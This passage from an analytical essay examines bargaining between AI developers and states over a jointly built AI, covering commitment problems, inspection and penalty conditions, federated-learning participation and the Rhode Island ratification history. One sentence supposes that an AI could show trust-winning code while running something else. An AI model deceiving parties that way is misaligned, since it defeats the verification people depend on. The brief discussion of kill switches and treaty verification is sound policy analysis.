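The most important assumption here is DiGiovanni and colleagues' assumption that everyone knows everyone's payoffs. By reading A's program, B could learn how the program bargains, but not whether A had given it an honest estimate of what a race was worth. They suggest that related work on private information could extend the method. For instance, a program might reveal its owner's alternative only after checking that the other program wouldn't exploit the information. If B were weak, it would then have less reason to keep its alternative secret.

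DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, offers a looser model in which AI agents can make commitments gradually and choose what to learn about each other's commitments. They might bargain over, for example, the document that sets out how an AI they train together should behave. The model still leaves out private information, but DiGiovanni doesn't expect that including it would change which remedies are most promising. That seems plausible for remedies that make a failed negotiation less harmful, but less convincing for those that help parties reach a deal, since Myerson and Satterthwaite's buyer and seller miss worthwhile deals even though their agreements are binding.

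### The multimatum

*Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) proposes a procedure for two parties that doesn't require either to report an alternative. The first party offers a set of outcomes. The second either picks an outcome from it or replies with its own set, which must be at least as large. If the second party replies with a set, the first must choose an outcome from that set.

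Suppose A and B use this procedure to divide the joint AI's effort, and a set's size is the range of percentages it covers. If A offers every division that gives A at least 70%, the set covers 30 points. B can reply with every division that gives A at most 30%, and the most A can then choose is 30%. A does better by offering every division that gives it at least half. B then picks the even split, because any reply at least as large would let A choose 50% or more.

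Echenique and Núñez score an outcome for each party by the fraction of all options that the party likes no better than that outcome. In equilibrium, the multimatum makes the lower of the two parties' scores as high as possible. Under fairly mild conditions, each party likes the outcome at least as much as half of the options. A referee can enforce the rules without knowing either party's preferences, though the analysis assumes that the parties know each other's.

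The procedure doesn't guarantee either party as much as its alternative is worth. It leads A and B to an even split, which A would refuse if racing were worth 54 to it. Echenique and Núñez leave adding an outside option to later research, and they expect that extending the method to more than two parties will be difficult.

A referee could try to protect both parties by allowing only divisions inside the bargaining range. For A and B, the multimatum would then select the middle of the range, which is also Nash's solution. But the referee would have to ask A and B for their alternatives to find the range. If A claimed 46 instead of 36, the range would start at 51.1% for A instead of 40%, and A would get 56, the same amount it got by bluffing under Nash's solution.

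## Will the parties keep to the deal once the AI exists?

Suppose A and B are honest with each other and sign a deal worth 51 to A and 39 to B. Building the joint AI takes years, and in that time either developer may find that it could do better by leaving. Individual rationality therefore has to hold again at every point where a party can still leave. If h stands for everything that has happened so far, the deal must satisfy

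EUᵢ(π | h) ≥ dᵢ(h) for every party i that could leave at that point.

Either side of the inequality can change after the parties sign. A breakthrough in B's own laboratory could raise the value of racing from 24 to 42, which is more than the 39 B gets from the deal. A party can also come to expect less from the joint AI. Alice expected 27 from her bet on the colour of the cake, but once the cake turns out to be green, she can expect nothing and would go back to her alternative of 24 if she still could. An efficient objective contains such bets whenever the parties' beliefs differ, because it shifts weight towards whoever predicts better.

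The joint project may teach B how to build an AI alone. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause AI development, one six months behind the other. In the main scenario, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. Engineers who work side by side would probably learn faster.

After B's breakthrough, A and B could still save their deal by renegotiating, because without a deal A would get 36 and B would get 42, which together is less than the 90 they could share. Nash's solution would now give A 42 instead of 51. But if A can foresee such a change, it may refuse to sign the original deal.

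### A promise that the stronger party would break

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that an expected shift in power can prevent a deal even when the parties know everything about each other. Suppose the joint AI produces 10 of its 90 units of value while the developers are building it and the other 80 afterwards. B hosts the system and could seize it once it works. Seizing it would be worth 60 to B, after subtracting the damage caused.

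In the second period, B will therefore insist on at least 60 of the remaining 80 units, whatever it promised earlier. So B can credibly offer A at most 30 units, all 10 from the first period and 20 from the second. A can get 36 by racing now, so it refuses. B ends up with 24, although it would have accepted 39 if it could have committed to that amount.

Powell's general condition compares the shift in power with the gain from cooperating. Leaving out the discount for delay, no deal can hold if

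d_B(later) − d_B(now) > V − d_A(now) − d_B(now),

where V is the total value of the deal. Here B's fallback rises by 60 − 24 = 36, but the gain from cooperating is only 90 − 60 = 30. If the takeover were worth 54 or less to B, the two developers could agree.

Powell holds that the same problem obstructs a lottery over an indivisible prize, because the loser may ignore the draw. In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell adds that a party in power may turn down a worthwhile investment because it would strengthen a rival. A could reject a profitable joint project for the same reason if the work would teach B too much.

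Powell's strongest statistical evidence comes from American state politics, where legislators who expect to lose power make their policies harder to reverse. Powell concedes that this is limited evidence about places with weak institutions, and that the condition seems to require a very large shift in power. AI might produce such a shift: *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* estimates a more than 50% chance that a country that developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage, after which nobody could punish it for breaking a treaty. That estimate is a personal judgement, and Fearon's argument that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser counts against it.

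B could try to make its promise more believable. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Good behaviour today is weak evidence, because a country may behave well only while others can still punish it, and its leaders or their aims may change. Spending money as a show of goodwill doesn't help either, because a country that secretly planned to dominate the others would gain even more from their trust and so would spend just as much.

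An escrow, in which a country forfeits assets if it breaks its promise, makes breaking the promise less attractive. If B would lose 21 by seizing the joint AI, the takeover would be worth only 39, and B could keep to the original deal. The assets would have to stay out of B's reach after the takeover and still be worth having. Patell and Guest warn that sums that look enormous today may seem trivial to a country that powerful AI has made rich.

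A may not need complete reassurance. If A thinks B has only a 50% chance of being able to seize the AI, B can offer all 10 units from the first period and promise 41 from the second. A then expects 10 + 0.5 × 41 + 0.5 × 20 = 40.5, which is better than racing.

The parties can also bargain over the shift in power itself. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows that, with complete information, shifts in power never lead to war if countries can negotiate over what determines their power, for example by creating a demilitarised zone. A and B would only need to make a takeover difficult enough to reduce its value from 60 to 54.

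Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes safeguards of this kind. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and half the data centres, but the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the AI's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and divide them among the founding members, two-thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them. These measures protect the finished system better than they protect the knowledge of how to build it, so the proposal also bars members from training frontier models outside the project without permission.

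### Join, cheat or stay out

Faced with such a ban, B can join and obey the rules, join and secretly build its own AI, or stay out. Joining and obeying has to be better for B than either alternative.

Let V be what honest membership is worth to B, d what staying out is worth, and G how much B would gain by cheating if nobody punished it. Inspectors penalise a cheat with probability q, but they also make mistakes and penalise an honest member with probability f. If the penalty costs B an amount F, the two conditions are

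(q − f) · F ≥ G, so that honesty beats cheating, and

V − f · F ≥ d, so that joining beats staying out.

A larger penalty makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. Suppose V is 39, d is 24 and G is 12.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Chance of penalising an honest member | Smallest penalty that deters B | Largest penalty at which B would join honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 26.7 | 300 |
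| 20% | 5% | 80 | 300 |
| 20% | 15% | 240 | 100 |

No penalty works in the last row. With a penalty of 100, honest membership is worth 24 to B and cheating is worth 51 − 20 = 31, so B would join to cheat. Even the second row may be unrealistic, because the others need a way to impose a loss of 80 on B. If the worst they can do is take away the 39 that B gets from the project, q must exceed f by at least 31 percentage points.

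Violations also vary in severity. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* assumes that an AI agreement collapses as soon as anyone detects cheating, but notes that real violations would range from a refused inspection to a secret data centre. If every refused inspection ended the deal, f would be high.

Gan's model adds the cost of inspections. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if they race openly, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond. A country caught cheating in time gets 1.0, as in an open race, so it gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. A 32% chance would deter a country that compares average payoffs, but one that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time.

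Inspectors have to find a secret programme before the follower uses it to catch up. A programme launched at the start of the pause would need 12 months. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so one launched after two years would need only 5.7 months. Inspections then have to be more frequent, and their cost per country rises from 0.86 at the start to 1.80 after two years. A country gains only 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed. The agreement lasts 31.8 months if inspections cost half as much, and the countries never sign it if inspections cost twice as much.

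Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. The model assumes that inspectors never accuse an honest country, that a country can't stop cheating once it starts, and that inspections cost money but reveal no secrets. It also counts overtaking the paused leader as a strategic victory, although in the main scenario the leader would still be the first to reach the most advanced level of AI. When Gan uses that scenario's much higher risk of catastrophe, the leader at first prefers to keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating. The leader's threat to resume becomes credible only after 6.1 months, so the agreement works only from then until month 10.4.

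Companies can hide progress by not releasing their latest systems. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose internal systems become visible only when they deploy them. A longer delay before deployment lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can react, which makes a slower pace harder to sustain.

G may be smaller than these models suggest. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather cooperate as long as the other does. If a secret project would endanger B as much as A, G could be negative, and B would keep to the deal even without a penalty for cheating. Inspections would still matter, because B might cheat if it suspected A of cheating.

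### Can a merger remove the need for trust?

Dai's 2008 merger proposal would avoid most of this monitoring, because the AIs would check the new AI only once and would then have nothing left to cheat with. Dai contrasted the AIs with companies, which also save on contracts by merging but must then keep monitoring managers and employees who may act in their own interest.

Dai thought it would be much easier to check a new AI during construction than to prove what code an existing AI is running. Instead of building a new AI, existing AIs could rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal, perhaps with a trusted third party verifying the changes. But once only two groups remained, there might be no third party left to do this.

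All this is harder if the AIs are neural networks, whose objectives may be spread across the same connections as everything else they have learned. Two networks might be able to merge if each could isolate the part that evaluates outcomes, since the new AI could average the two evaluations without anyone fully understanding them. If merging was valuable, AIs with separable objectives would also have an advantage, so developers might come to favour them. But the parties would probably still have to understand each other's objectives to agree on how much weight each should get. An AI could also show code designed to win trust while running something else.

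A single check is enough only if the objective then stays fixed. A joint AI that keeps learning, or that helps to build its successor, could drift from what the parties approved. Patell and Guest expect it to be very hard to make a guarantee last through many generations of AI systems, and point out that a method for doing so could lock in bad principles. States and companies also can't merge as completely as Dai's AIs. After pooling their chips, they would still have their staff, territory and weapons, and could use them to break the deal.

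### Options that the joint AI uses up

An AI that follows its objective perfectly can still leave the parties with too few choices. The objective reflects what they wanted when they negotiated it, so it gives the AI no reason to preserve anything they might want later. If specialising produces slightly more value under the current terms, the AI will specialise, even if this makes other goals impossible.

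Suppose a specialised plan for the joint AI is worth 51 to A and 39 to B, and a more flexible plan is worth 49 to A and 37 to B. There is a 20% chance that B's goals will change, in which case the specialised plan would be worth nothing to B and the flexible one 35. B then expects 0.8 × 39 = 31.2 from the specialised plan and 0.8 × 37 + 0.2 × 35 = 36.6 from the flexible one. B gains 5.4 from flexibility and A loses 2, so both could benefit if B compensated A. But an AI given only their current goals would choose the specialised plan.

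A developer that loses its alternatives can also get less in the next negotiation. If the joint AI moved B's chips and staff to sites that A controlled, the value of B's alternative might fall from 24 to 4. Nash's solution would then give A 61 and B 29, even though neither developer's goals had changed.

The designers could penalise the AI for reducing each party's ability to achieve a range of possible goals. This would help with renegotiation, but it could also make the AI too cautious, since many useful projects can't be undone. The penalty would also need a rule for cases where preserving one party's options reduces another's.

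### The right to leave

A right of withdrawal can persuade a nervous party to join. Suppose B thinks the joint AI has a 60% chance of being worth 39 to it and a 40% chance of being worth nothing. If B can't leave, it expects 23.4, slightly less than the 24 it would get by racing, so it refuses. If B can leave a bad deal and recover enough chips and staff to get 20, it expects 0.6 × 39 + 0.4 × 20 = 31.4, so it joins. If A gets 51 when B stays and 30 when B leaves, A expects 42.6, so it accepts too.

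The same right can ruin the deal if B can leave with A's methods. Suppose this makes leaving worth 45 to B and reduces A's payoff to 20. B would then leave even if the joint AI served it well, and A wouldn't sign. To make B willing to join, and to stay if the AI served it well, leaving has to be worth between 1.5 and 39 to B. The contract could aim for that range by returning B's chips but restricting what B may build with them for some years. This would require inspections even after B left.

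Because B might leave, A may keep its best methods to itself. The joint AI would then be worse than it could have been, even if B stays. Powell describes a similar hold-up problem, in which a party won't invest because it expects to have too little power later to benefit from the investment.

A long notice period would give A time to prepare for B's departure, but it would help B cheat if A also had to wait before responding to violations. In Gan's model, a one-month delay in restarting development moves the end of the agreement from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. A better contract might require long notice for ordinary withdrawals but let a party suspend its obligations immediately if inspectors found a serious violation.

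The parties could also sign for a limited time. Under Forethought's draft treaty, members would replace the agreement within five years of developing artificial general intelligence or in 2045, whichever came first. They could then join without accepting permanent terms, but the new talks could take place just after the project had made one member much stronger. If those talks failed and the kill switches still worked, any founding member could prevent the others from using the AI. That would give a weak member some protection against a takeover, but it would also let that member hold up a deal everyone else wanted.

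## Do groups leave a shared model that serves them worse than their own?

Hospitals that train a model together can measure their alternative to sharing it, while an AI developer can only guess what a race would be worth to it. Each hospital can train a second model on its own patients' records, test both models on records it held back, and use whichever makes fewer mistakes.

Federated learning lets data holders train a shared model without handing over their data. A server sends every participant the current model. Each participant trains it on its own data and returns only the updated parameters, the numbers that make up the model. The server averages these into a new shared model and starts the next round. Phones use it to learn word prediction without sending anyone's messages to the server. The standard version, federated averaging, doesn't check whether the shared model is useful to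 each participant.

### When a large hospital does better alone

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, calculated when data holders would stay together. Suppose several hospitals each want to estimate how well a procedure works on their own patients. Pooling reduces random error, but it also introduces bias, because patients differ between hospitals. A hospital with n samples has an expected squared error of μ/n by itself, where μ is the noise in a single sample. If it joins a pool of N samples, its expected error is

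μ/N + σ² · [(N − n)² + S] / N²,

where σ² measures how much the true values vary between hospitals and S is the sum of the squares of the other hospitals' sample sizes.

In one of Donahue and Kleinberg's examples, μ is 10 and σ² is 1. Two small hospitals have 5 samples each and a large one has 25.

| Who pools | First small hospital's error | Second small hospital's error | Large hospital's error |
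|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| The two small hospitals | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| The second small hospital and the large one | 2.00 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All three | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

The large hospital leaves the three-way pool because its error is lower when it works alone. It would like to pool with just one small hospital, but each small hospital would rather pool with the other. The only stable arrangement is for the two small hospitals to pool and the large one to work alone. The small hospitals are slightly better off without the large one, whose data would dominate the average.

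If all the hospitals are the same size, they prefer to pool when each has fewer than μ/σ² samples, which is 10 here, and prefer their own models above that number. For three hospitals with 25 samples each, pooling would double each hospital's error from 0.4 to 0.8.

The conflict shrinks if each participant can mix the shared model with its own in whatever proportion it likes. No participant then does better alone, but a group might still gain by leaving. With three participants of 30 samples and one of 300, the three small ones have an error of 0.280 in the full pool and 0.278 in a pool of their own. They do better by leaving, so the full pool isn't in the core. If each participant can also choose how much weight to give every other participant's model, the small participants' error in the full pool falls to 0.269 and no group gains by leaving, which suggests that the conflict came from having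 to use a single average.

### Training for the number of satisfied participants

*Maximizing Global Model Appeal in Federated Learning* (Cho, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, 2022) keeps the single model but changes its objective. It defines global model appeal as the share of participants whose requirements the shared model meets. In the experiments, each participant required the shared model to have a lower loss (a measure of error) than a model the participant had briefly trained alone.

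It is hard to train a model to maximise this share directly. A participant counts as either satisfied or not, so a small improvement usually leaves the total unchanged and gives the training algorithm nothing to follow. Cho and colleagues therefore replaced the sudden step with a smooth S-shaped curve, σ, and minimised the average of

σ(Fₖ(w) − ρₖ)

over all participants k. Here Fₖ(w) is the loss of the shared model w on k's data, and ρₖ is the highest loss that k will accept.

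Under this objective, a participant's influence on training is σ · (1 − σ). It peaks at 0.25 when the shared model's loss equals the participant's requirement, and falls to about 0.045 when the loss is 3 units above or below that requirement. Training therefore gives the most weight to participants whose requirements are narrowly met or narrowly missed, and little weight to those who are already well satisfied or would be hardest to win over.

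In one test, 100 participants trained a model to recognise clothing in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures. After the first 10 of 200 rounds, they could leave or rejoin depending on whether the model met their requirements. Under ordinary averaging, the final model appealed to 4% of participants and was 43.7% accurate, while under the new objective it appealed to 37% and was 70.9% accurate. With 500 participants and the handwritten characters of EMNIST, the new objective raised appeal from 2% to 25% and accuracy from 35.2% to 57.3%. Keeping more participants also gave the server more data to train on. The gain was smaller on Sent140, a set of tweets, where the model appealed to 43% of newcomers under the new objective and 37% under ordinary averaging.

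Most participants in the clothing and handwriting tests still preferred their own models, and they had little to gain from a better shared one. When newcomers to the clothing task used whichever model met their requirements, they averaged 98.8% accuracy with the new objective and 98.5% with ordinary averaging, a much smaller benefit than the server received.

Cho and colleagues also added participants who reported falsely high losses and sent noisy updates. Accuracy fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points, because the objective gives little weight to participants who seem very dissatisfied. Dishonest participants would have more influence if they reported losses that made them seem undecided.

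### Putting individual rationality into the average

*Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes individual rationality an explicit constraint. Each participant estimates how the shared model's accuracy on its data would change if its own update had more or less weight in the average. It reports these estimates and the lowest accuracy it would accept. The server then looks for weights that give every participant at least its minimum accuracy. If it can't find any, it minimises the sum of the squared shortfalls.

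The server plans with several sets of weights. It tries to make each participant's average utility across these sets high enough, then uses the average of the weights. If extra weight brings diminishing returns, the averaged weights give the participant at least as much utility as the plan required, which leaves a safety margin. The share of participants who accepted the shared model for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, rose from 29% with one set of weights to 53% with five.

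Ordinary averaging kept only 11% of participants on the same task and reached an accuracy of 16.6%, compared with 66.9% for the new method. The first averaged model was often worse than the participants' own models, so many rejected it. The next one had fewer contributions and was worse still. When the researchers forced everyone to take part for the first five rounds, ordinary averaging reached 47.7%, so this bad start accounted for more than half of the gap.

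Even under the new method, nearly half of the participants left. The method allows participants to fall short of their minimums, and it assumes that they report those minimums truthfully. A participant that overstated its minimum might get more weight, much as developer A got a larger share by exaggerating its alternative.

### Who collects the data?

Participants may like the shared model but still want others to supply the data. Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2021), in *One for One, or All for All*, call a set of contributions stable if nobody could contribute less and still reach their accuracy target. Stable contributions exist if accuracy responds smoothly enough to each participant's data, but some learning problems have none. The smallest stable plan can need more data than the smallest plan that meets everyone's target, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of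 participants. In their experiments with ordinary averaging, many participants would have preferred to cut their contributions to 25% or even 1%.

*Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) gives a two-person example of such waste. Both participants need a model that handles two kinds of case. One sees the first kind 98% of the time and the second 2% of the time, and the other sees the reverse. If each contributes one example, there is a 96% chance that the two examples cover both kinds. If one contributes nothing, the other needs about 160 examples for the same chance. This second arrangement is also an equilibrium, because the contributor can't reach its target with fewer examples and the free-rider has no reason to help.

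Procaccia and colleagues propose choosing a low-cost plan and paying each participant exactly what its data cost to collect. Participants then can't gain by misreporting what kind of data they have, but someone has to fund the payments.

One departure can also lead to others. In an example from *Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning* (2021), the participant with the most data gains nothing from the others and leaves. The participant with the second-most data could gain only from the first, so it leaves too, and this continues until nobody is left. *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* shows that payments can prevent a similar collapse when participants have private information. Where payments aren't possible, the paper's mechanism checks participants' claims and, with high probability, makes full cooperation an equilibrium.

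*Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes dividing the gains so that the most dissatisfied subgroup has as little reason as possible to leave. Some subgroups may still have a reason to leave. In the earlier example, where three parties share 90 and any pair could get 70 by leaving, the best division still gives every pair 10 less than that.

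### Language models and conflicting preferences

Developers often train chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that the standard approach fits one reward function to the whole population, although different types of user want different things. In simplified form, the developer looks for the model π that maximises

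Σ w_g · U_g(π),

where w_g is group g's share of the users and U_g(π) is what the model is worth to that group. A participation constraint keeps this sum but rules out any model for which U_g(π) < d_g for some group, where d_g is the value of that group's fallback model.

Suppose group X has 80% of the users, group Y has 20%, and each has a fallback worth 50. One shared model is worth 90 to X and 30 to Y, for an average of 78. Another is worth 80 to X and 55 to Y, for an average of 75. The ordinary objective selects the first model because its average is higher. The constrained objective selects the second because the first leaves Y below its fallback. The developer could get the same result by raising Y's weight from 0.2 to just over 0.32 and leaving X's at 0.8, but would have to know Y's fallback to calculate that weight.

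*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves a related result about choosing whose preferences to collect on a limited budget. The groups can be weighted so that at least one of the best-scoring choices meets every group's minimum. Other choices may have the same score but leave a group below its minimum, as happened with the weighted sum for A and B.

The designer also has to decide what counts as the fallback. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that designers usually leave this choice implicit. For a chatbot, the fallback could be an open-weight model or the same chatbot before its latest training.

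Some methods aren't designed to protect a fallback. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims to serve groups in proportion to their size. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) temporarily waives the penalty for harming one preference if the others gain enough. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) is closer to individual rationality, though it is a general training method rather than one for language models. It first lets the objectives compete, treats the result as the disagreement point, and maximises the product of the improvements over it.

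In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) guarantee each group a fraction of what it could get from the best fixed mix of answers for that group. Their model knows which groups a user belongs to and can answer different users differently. The groups may overlap, so the model can't simply learn a separate policy for each. The fraction depends on how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. If they choose an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 about 88% of the time, the fraction approaches 76% as the amount of data grows.

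In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group got about 93% of the value of its best fixed mix, compared with 78% under a method that ignored groups. A group whose fallback was worth 95% of that mix would still prefer to leave. Brodkey and colleagues show that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a larger fraction in every case, because a comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much. A group that trained its own model on the same kind of data would face the same limit, so its real fallback may be worse than its best fixed mix.

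### Choosing a model instead of sharing one

If users can choose among several models, they may not need to agree on one. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor who consults medical AIs from rival drug companies. Each AI's goals include good treatment for patients but also favour its own company's drugs. These biases cancel out when averaged, so the doctor's goal is roughly a weighted average of the AIs' goals. Suppose the doctor picks the one AI that helps most. If every AI gave poor advice, better advice would serve at least one company's goals, and that company would gain by offering it. In equilibrium, the doctor does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned AI.

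*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to many users with different goals. The result still holds if each provider can offer each user a different model, but it can fail if each provider must offer everyone the same one.

In a version of their example, two users each need a fact that both providers know. Provider 1 gains 1/3 if user 1 learns it and 2/3 if user 2 doesn't. Provider 2 has the same payoffs with the users swapped. If each provider has only one model, both prefer to reveal nothing, which gives them 2/3 each and the users almost nothing. With personalised models, provider 1 informs user 1 and provider 2 informs user 2, so both users get what they need and each provider gets only 1/3.

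Collina and colleagues tested their assumptions on opinion surveys, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Weighted combinations of the models' opinions matched the groups' opinions fairly well. Adding models improved the match, though some groups remained harder to match than others. The stricter assumption they use for a single model per provider fitted less well, with errors about 40% larger.

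For services such as medical advice or tutoring, competition could therefore replace much of the bargaining over a shared objective. But the theory assumes that each user cares only about the result of their own decision. It doesn't cover Gregg, who objects to what an AI does for his neighbours, or two countries that would each be in danger from the other's AI. It also doesn't cover an AI that sets one policy for everyone, because users can't each have a different version.

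### Why leaving is easier here than in an AI race

Participants in federated learning want accuracy, and chatbot users want good service. One participant or user can usually get more of these without threatening another. Leaving is also easy. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, training a participant's own model took only 100 steps, whereas few organisations can afford to build a frontier AI. A hospital can even keep both its own model and the shared one and compare them every month, but a developer that joins a shared AI project may have to give up its own model.

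A participant that leaves a shared model usually withdraws only its future contributions. Its departure can make the shared model worse, and if everyone leaves, each participant has only the model it could have trained alone. But when developer A leaves its deal with B, the two race, and both face a 40% risk of catastrophe.

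## How can a deal be changed so that a holdout no longer stops it?

When one party refuses, the others can try to change any part of the condition EUᵢ(π) ≥ dᵢ for every party i. They can make the joint AI worth more to everyone, give the holdout a larger share, go ahead without it, make its alternative worse, or seek agreement on less than a full objective. The right choice depends on why the party refuses and how it can block the deal. For instance, going ahead without the holdout won't work if it owns the only suitable chips.

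### A larger joint gain

Making the joint AI more valuable raises EUᵢ for every party. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler imagined that humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources, and suggested that cooperating would then be a safer way to get rich than fighting. He developed the argument in a 2024 article with the same title.

Suppose two parties each hold half of all resources, and each party values every doubling of its resources equally. If the total grows by 50%, an even split gives each party 0.58 doublings, while a 90% share would give one of them 1.43. A party would then try to grab 90% even if the attempt had a 50% chance of failing and leaving it where it started. If the total grows a thousandfold, an even split gives each party 10.0 doublings and a 90% share gives 10.8, so the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of failure is below 8%.

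The effect on developers A and B is large. When both were certain of winning a race, each needed two-thirds of the joint AI, so they had no deal. If the AI multiplied the world's resources by a thousand and they valued each doubling equally, each would need only about 8% of the total. (This counts losing the race, or a catastrophe, as no better than today.)

Growth doesn't help if a party's goals have no diminishing returns. If resources grow a thousandfold, a party that values every extra unit equally gets a thousand times as much from the deal, but also from winning the race, so it still needs a two-thirds share. A party that mainly wants to be ahead of its rival gains nothing if both grow equally. More resources wouldn't win over Gregg either, because he objects to what an AI does for heretics.

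Drexler concedes part of this. Vast wealth might ease competition over status, because everyone could live well despite large inequalities, but the desire for power over others would remain a problem. Even a state with no interest in status may care about relative strength because it fears attack. Drexler holds that defences could keep unequal parties safe from one another. Much of the argument depends on this claim, but he leaves the case for it to further work.

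Pursuing a larger gain can also mean building more powerful AI sooner. Forethought proposes that an international project fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and accepts that AGI would arrive earlier in exchange for more control over its development. The parties also have to believe in the growth before they have seen any of it.

### Paying the holdout

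Compensation raises the holdout's expected utility from the deal and lowers everyone else's. It can work only if the deal is worth more in total than the parties' alternatives combined. If racing is worth 54 to A and 24 to B, A refuses an even split worth 45, but B can offer A 60% of the joint AI and still do better than by racing. Compensation can't help if two developers are so overconfident that, to accept a deal, they would together need more than the joint AI is worth.

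Giving one holdout a larger share gives the others a reason to hold out too. Suppose five developers could each get 10 alone or 100 together, and they plan to take 20 each. If one insists on 30, the other four can agree and still get 17.5 each. If a second also demands 30, the remaining three get 13.3 each. If a third does the same, the last two get only 5 each, which is less than they would get alone, so the deal collapses even though each holdout thought it could survive their demand.

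A fixed formula reduces this temptation. Forethought's project would reserve 10% of its equity for countries in good standing, meaning those that don't train frontier models without permission or attack its members. It would divide half of that equity equally among the countries and half by population, so a country couldn't get more by signing late. But the formula offers a country the same share whether it is bluffing or has a good alternative, so a country that really could do better alone would turn the offer down.

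### Going ahead without everyone

The parties can also drop the words "for every party i" and let those who are willing proceed. The United States did this in the 1780s. Under the Articles of Confederation, its first constitution, all thirteen state legislatures had to approve any amendment. In 1781 Congress proposed a 5% duty on imports to pay the country's war debt. Only Rhode Island refused, which defeated the duty, according to *Introduction to Ratification in Rhode Island* (2023), a history from CSAC, a University of Wisconsin centre that studies the American Constitution. Some Rhode Islanders feared that the revenue would make Congress independent of the states, and others didn't want to pay speculators the full value of debt they had bought cheaply.

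The US Constitution, drafted by a convention in 1787, needed only nine states to ratify it and would bind only those that did. James Madison, one of the delegates, argued in *Federalist 43* (1788) that requiring unanimity would have exposed the whole country to "the caprice or corruption of a single member". Rhode Island sent no delegates, and its voters rejected the Constitution by 2,714 to 238 in a referendum that supporters in the two largest towns boycotted. Its legislature rejected 11 attempts at ratification, according to Payne's *Rogue Island*, an article for the US National Archives. The ninth state still ratified in June 1788, and the new government began work the following year.

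The new rule also changed what a state got by refusing. Rhode Island said no in 1782 and kept the arrangement it preferred. After 1788 it could no longer keep the old confederation, because the other states were leaving, so it had to either join the new union or stand alone.

Dropping unanimity made the change less legitimate, because the Articles had promised each state a veto. Madison admitted in *Federalist No. 40* that the convention had departed from its instructions on this point. In *Federalist No. 43*, he argued that the country's safety and happiness came before any political institution. He also compared the Articles to a treaty, which the other parties may declare void when one party breaks it, and the states had broken the Articles many times. A majority of a joint AI's owners could make the same arguments for removing a minority's veto. A party that joins because it has a veto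 should therefore ask what would stop the others from starting a new project without it.

Nine states could also form a union without much danger from the other four. But if a group builds a joint AI and a capable rival stays out, the group may still have to race against that rival, so it gets only part of the benefit.

### Making refusal worse

The new Congress at first exempted Rhode Island's merchants from import taxes until January 1790, then extended the exemption so that the state could hold a ratifying convention. The convention met in March and adjourned without a vote. On 18 May the Senate passed a bill to ban trade with Rhode Island by land and sea, with fines and up to six months in prison for violators, and demanded $25,000 from the state towards the old confederation's expenses. Providence told its delegates to join Newport and other towns in asking Congress for protection if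 the convention failed to ratify. On 29 May Rhode Island ratified by 34 votes to 32.

The trade bill lowered dᵢ, but Rhode Island's reasons for refusing had also weakened. Its ruling party had been paying off the state's war debt in paper money that had lost most of its value, a practice the Constitution would end by banning such money. The party had paid off the debt by September 1789, and CSAC describes its leaders as looking for a way to ratify without seeming inconsistent. Still, when the convention reassembled on 24 May, one supporter counted a majority of twelve against ratification. Ratification eventually passed by two votes, so the pressure from Congress may well have decided the result.

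American chip controls lower the value of a separate AI for Chinese developers, which had been getting around earlier controls by renting computing power abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also requires licences for such chips in five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because someone there might divert them. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, said the rule should stop companies from using remote access to avoid existing restrictions.

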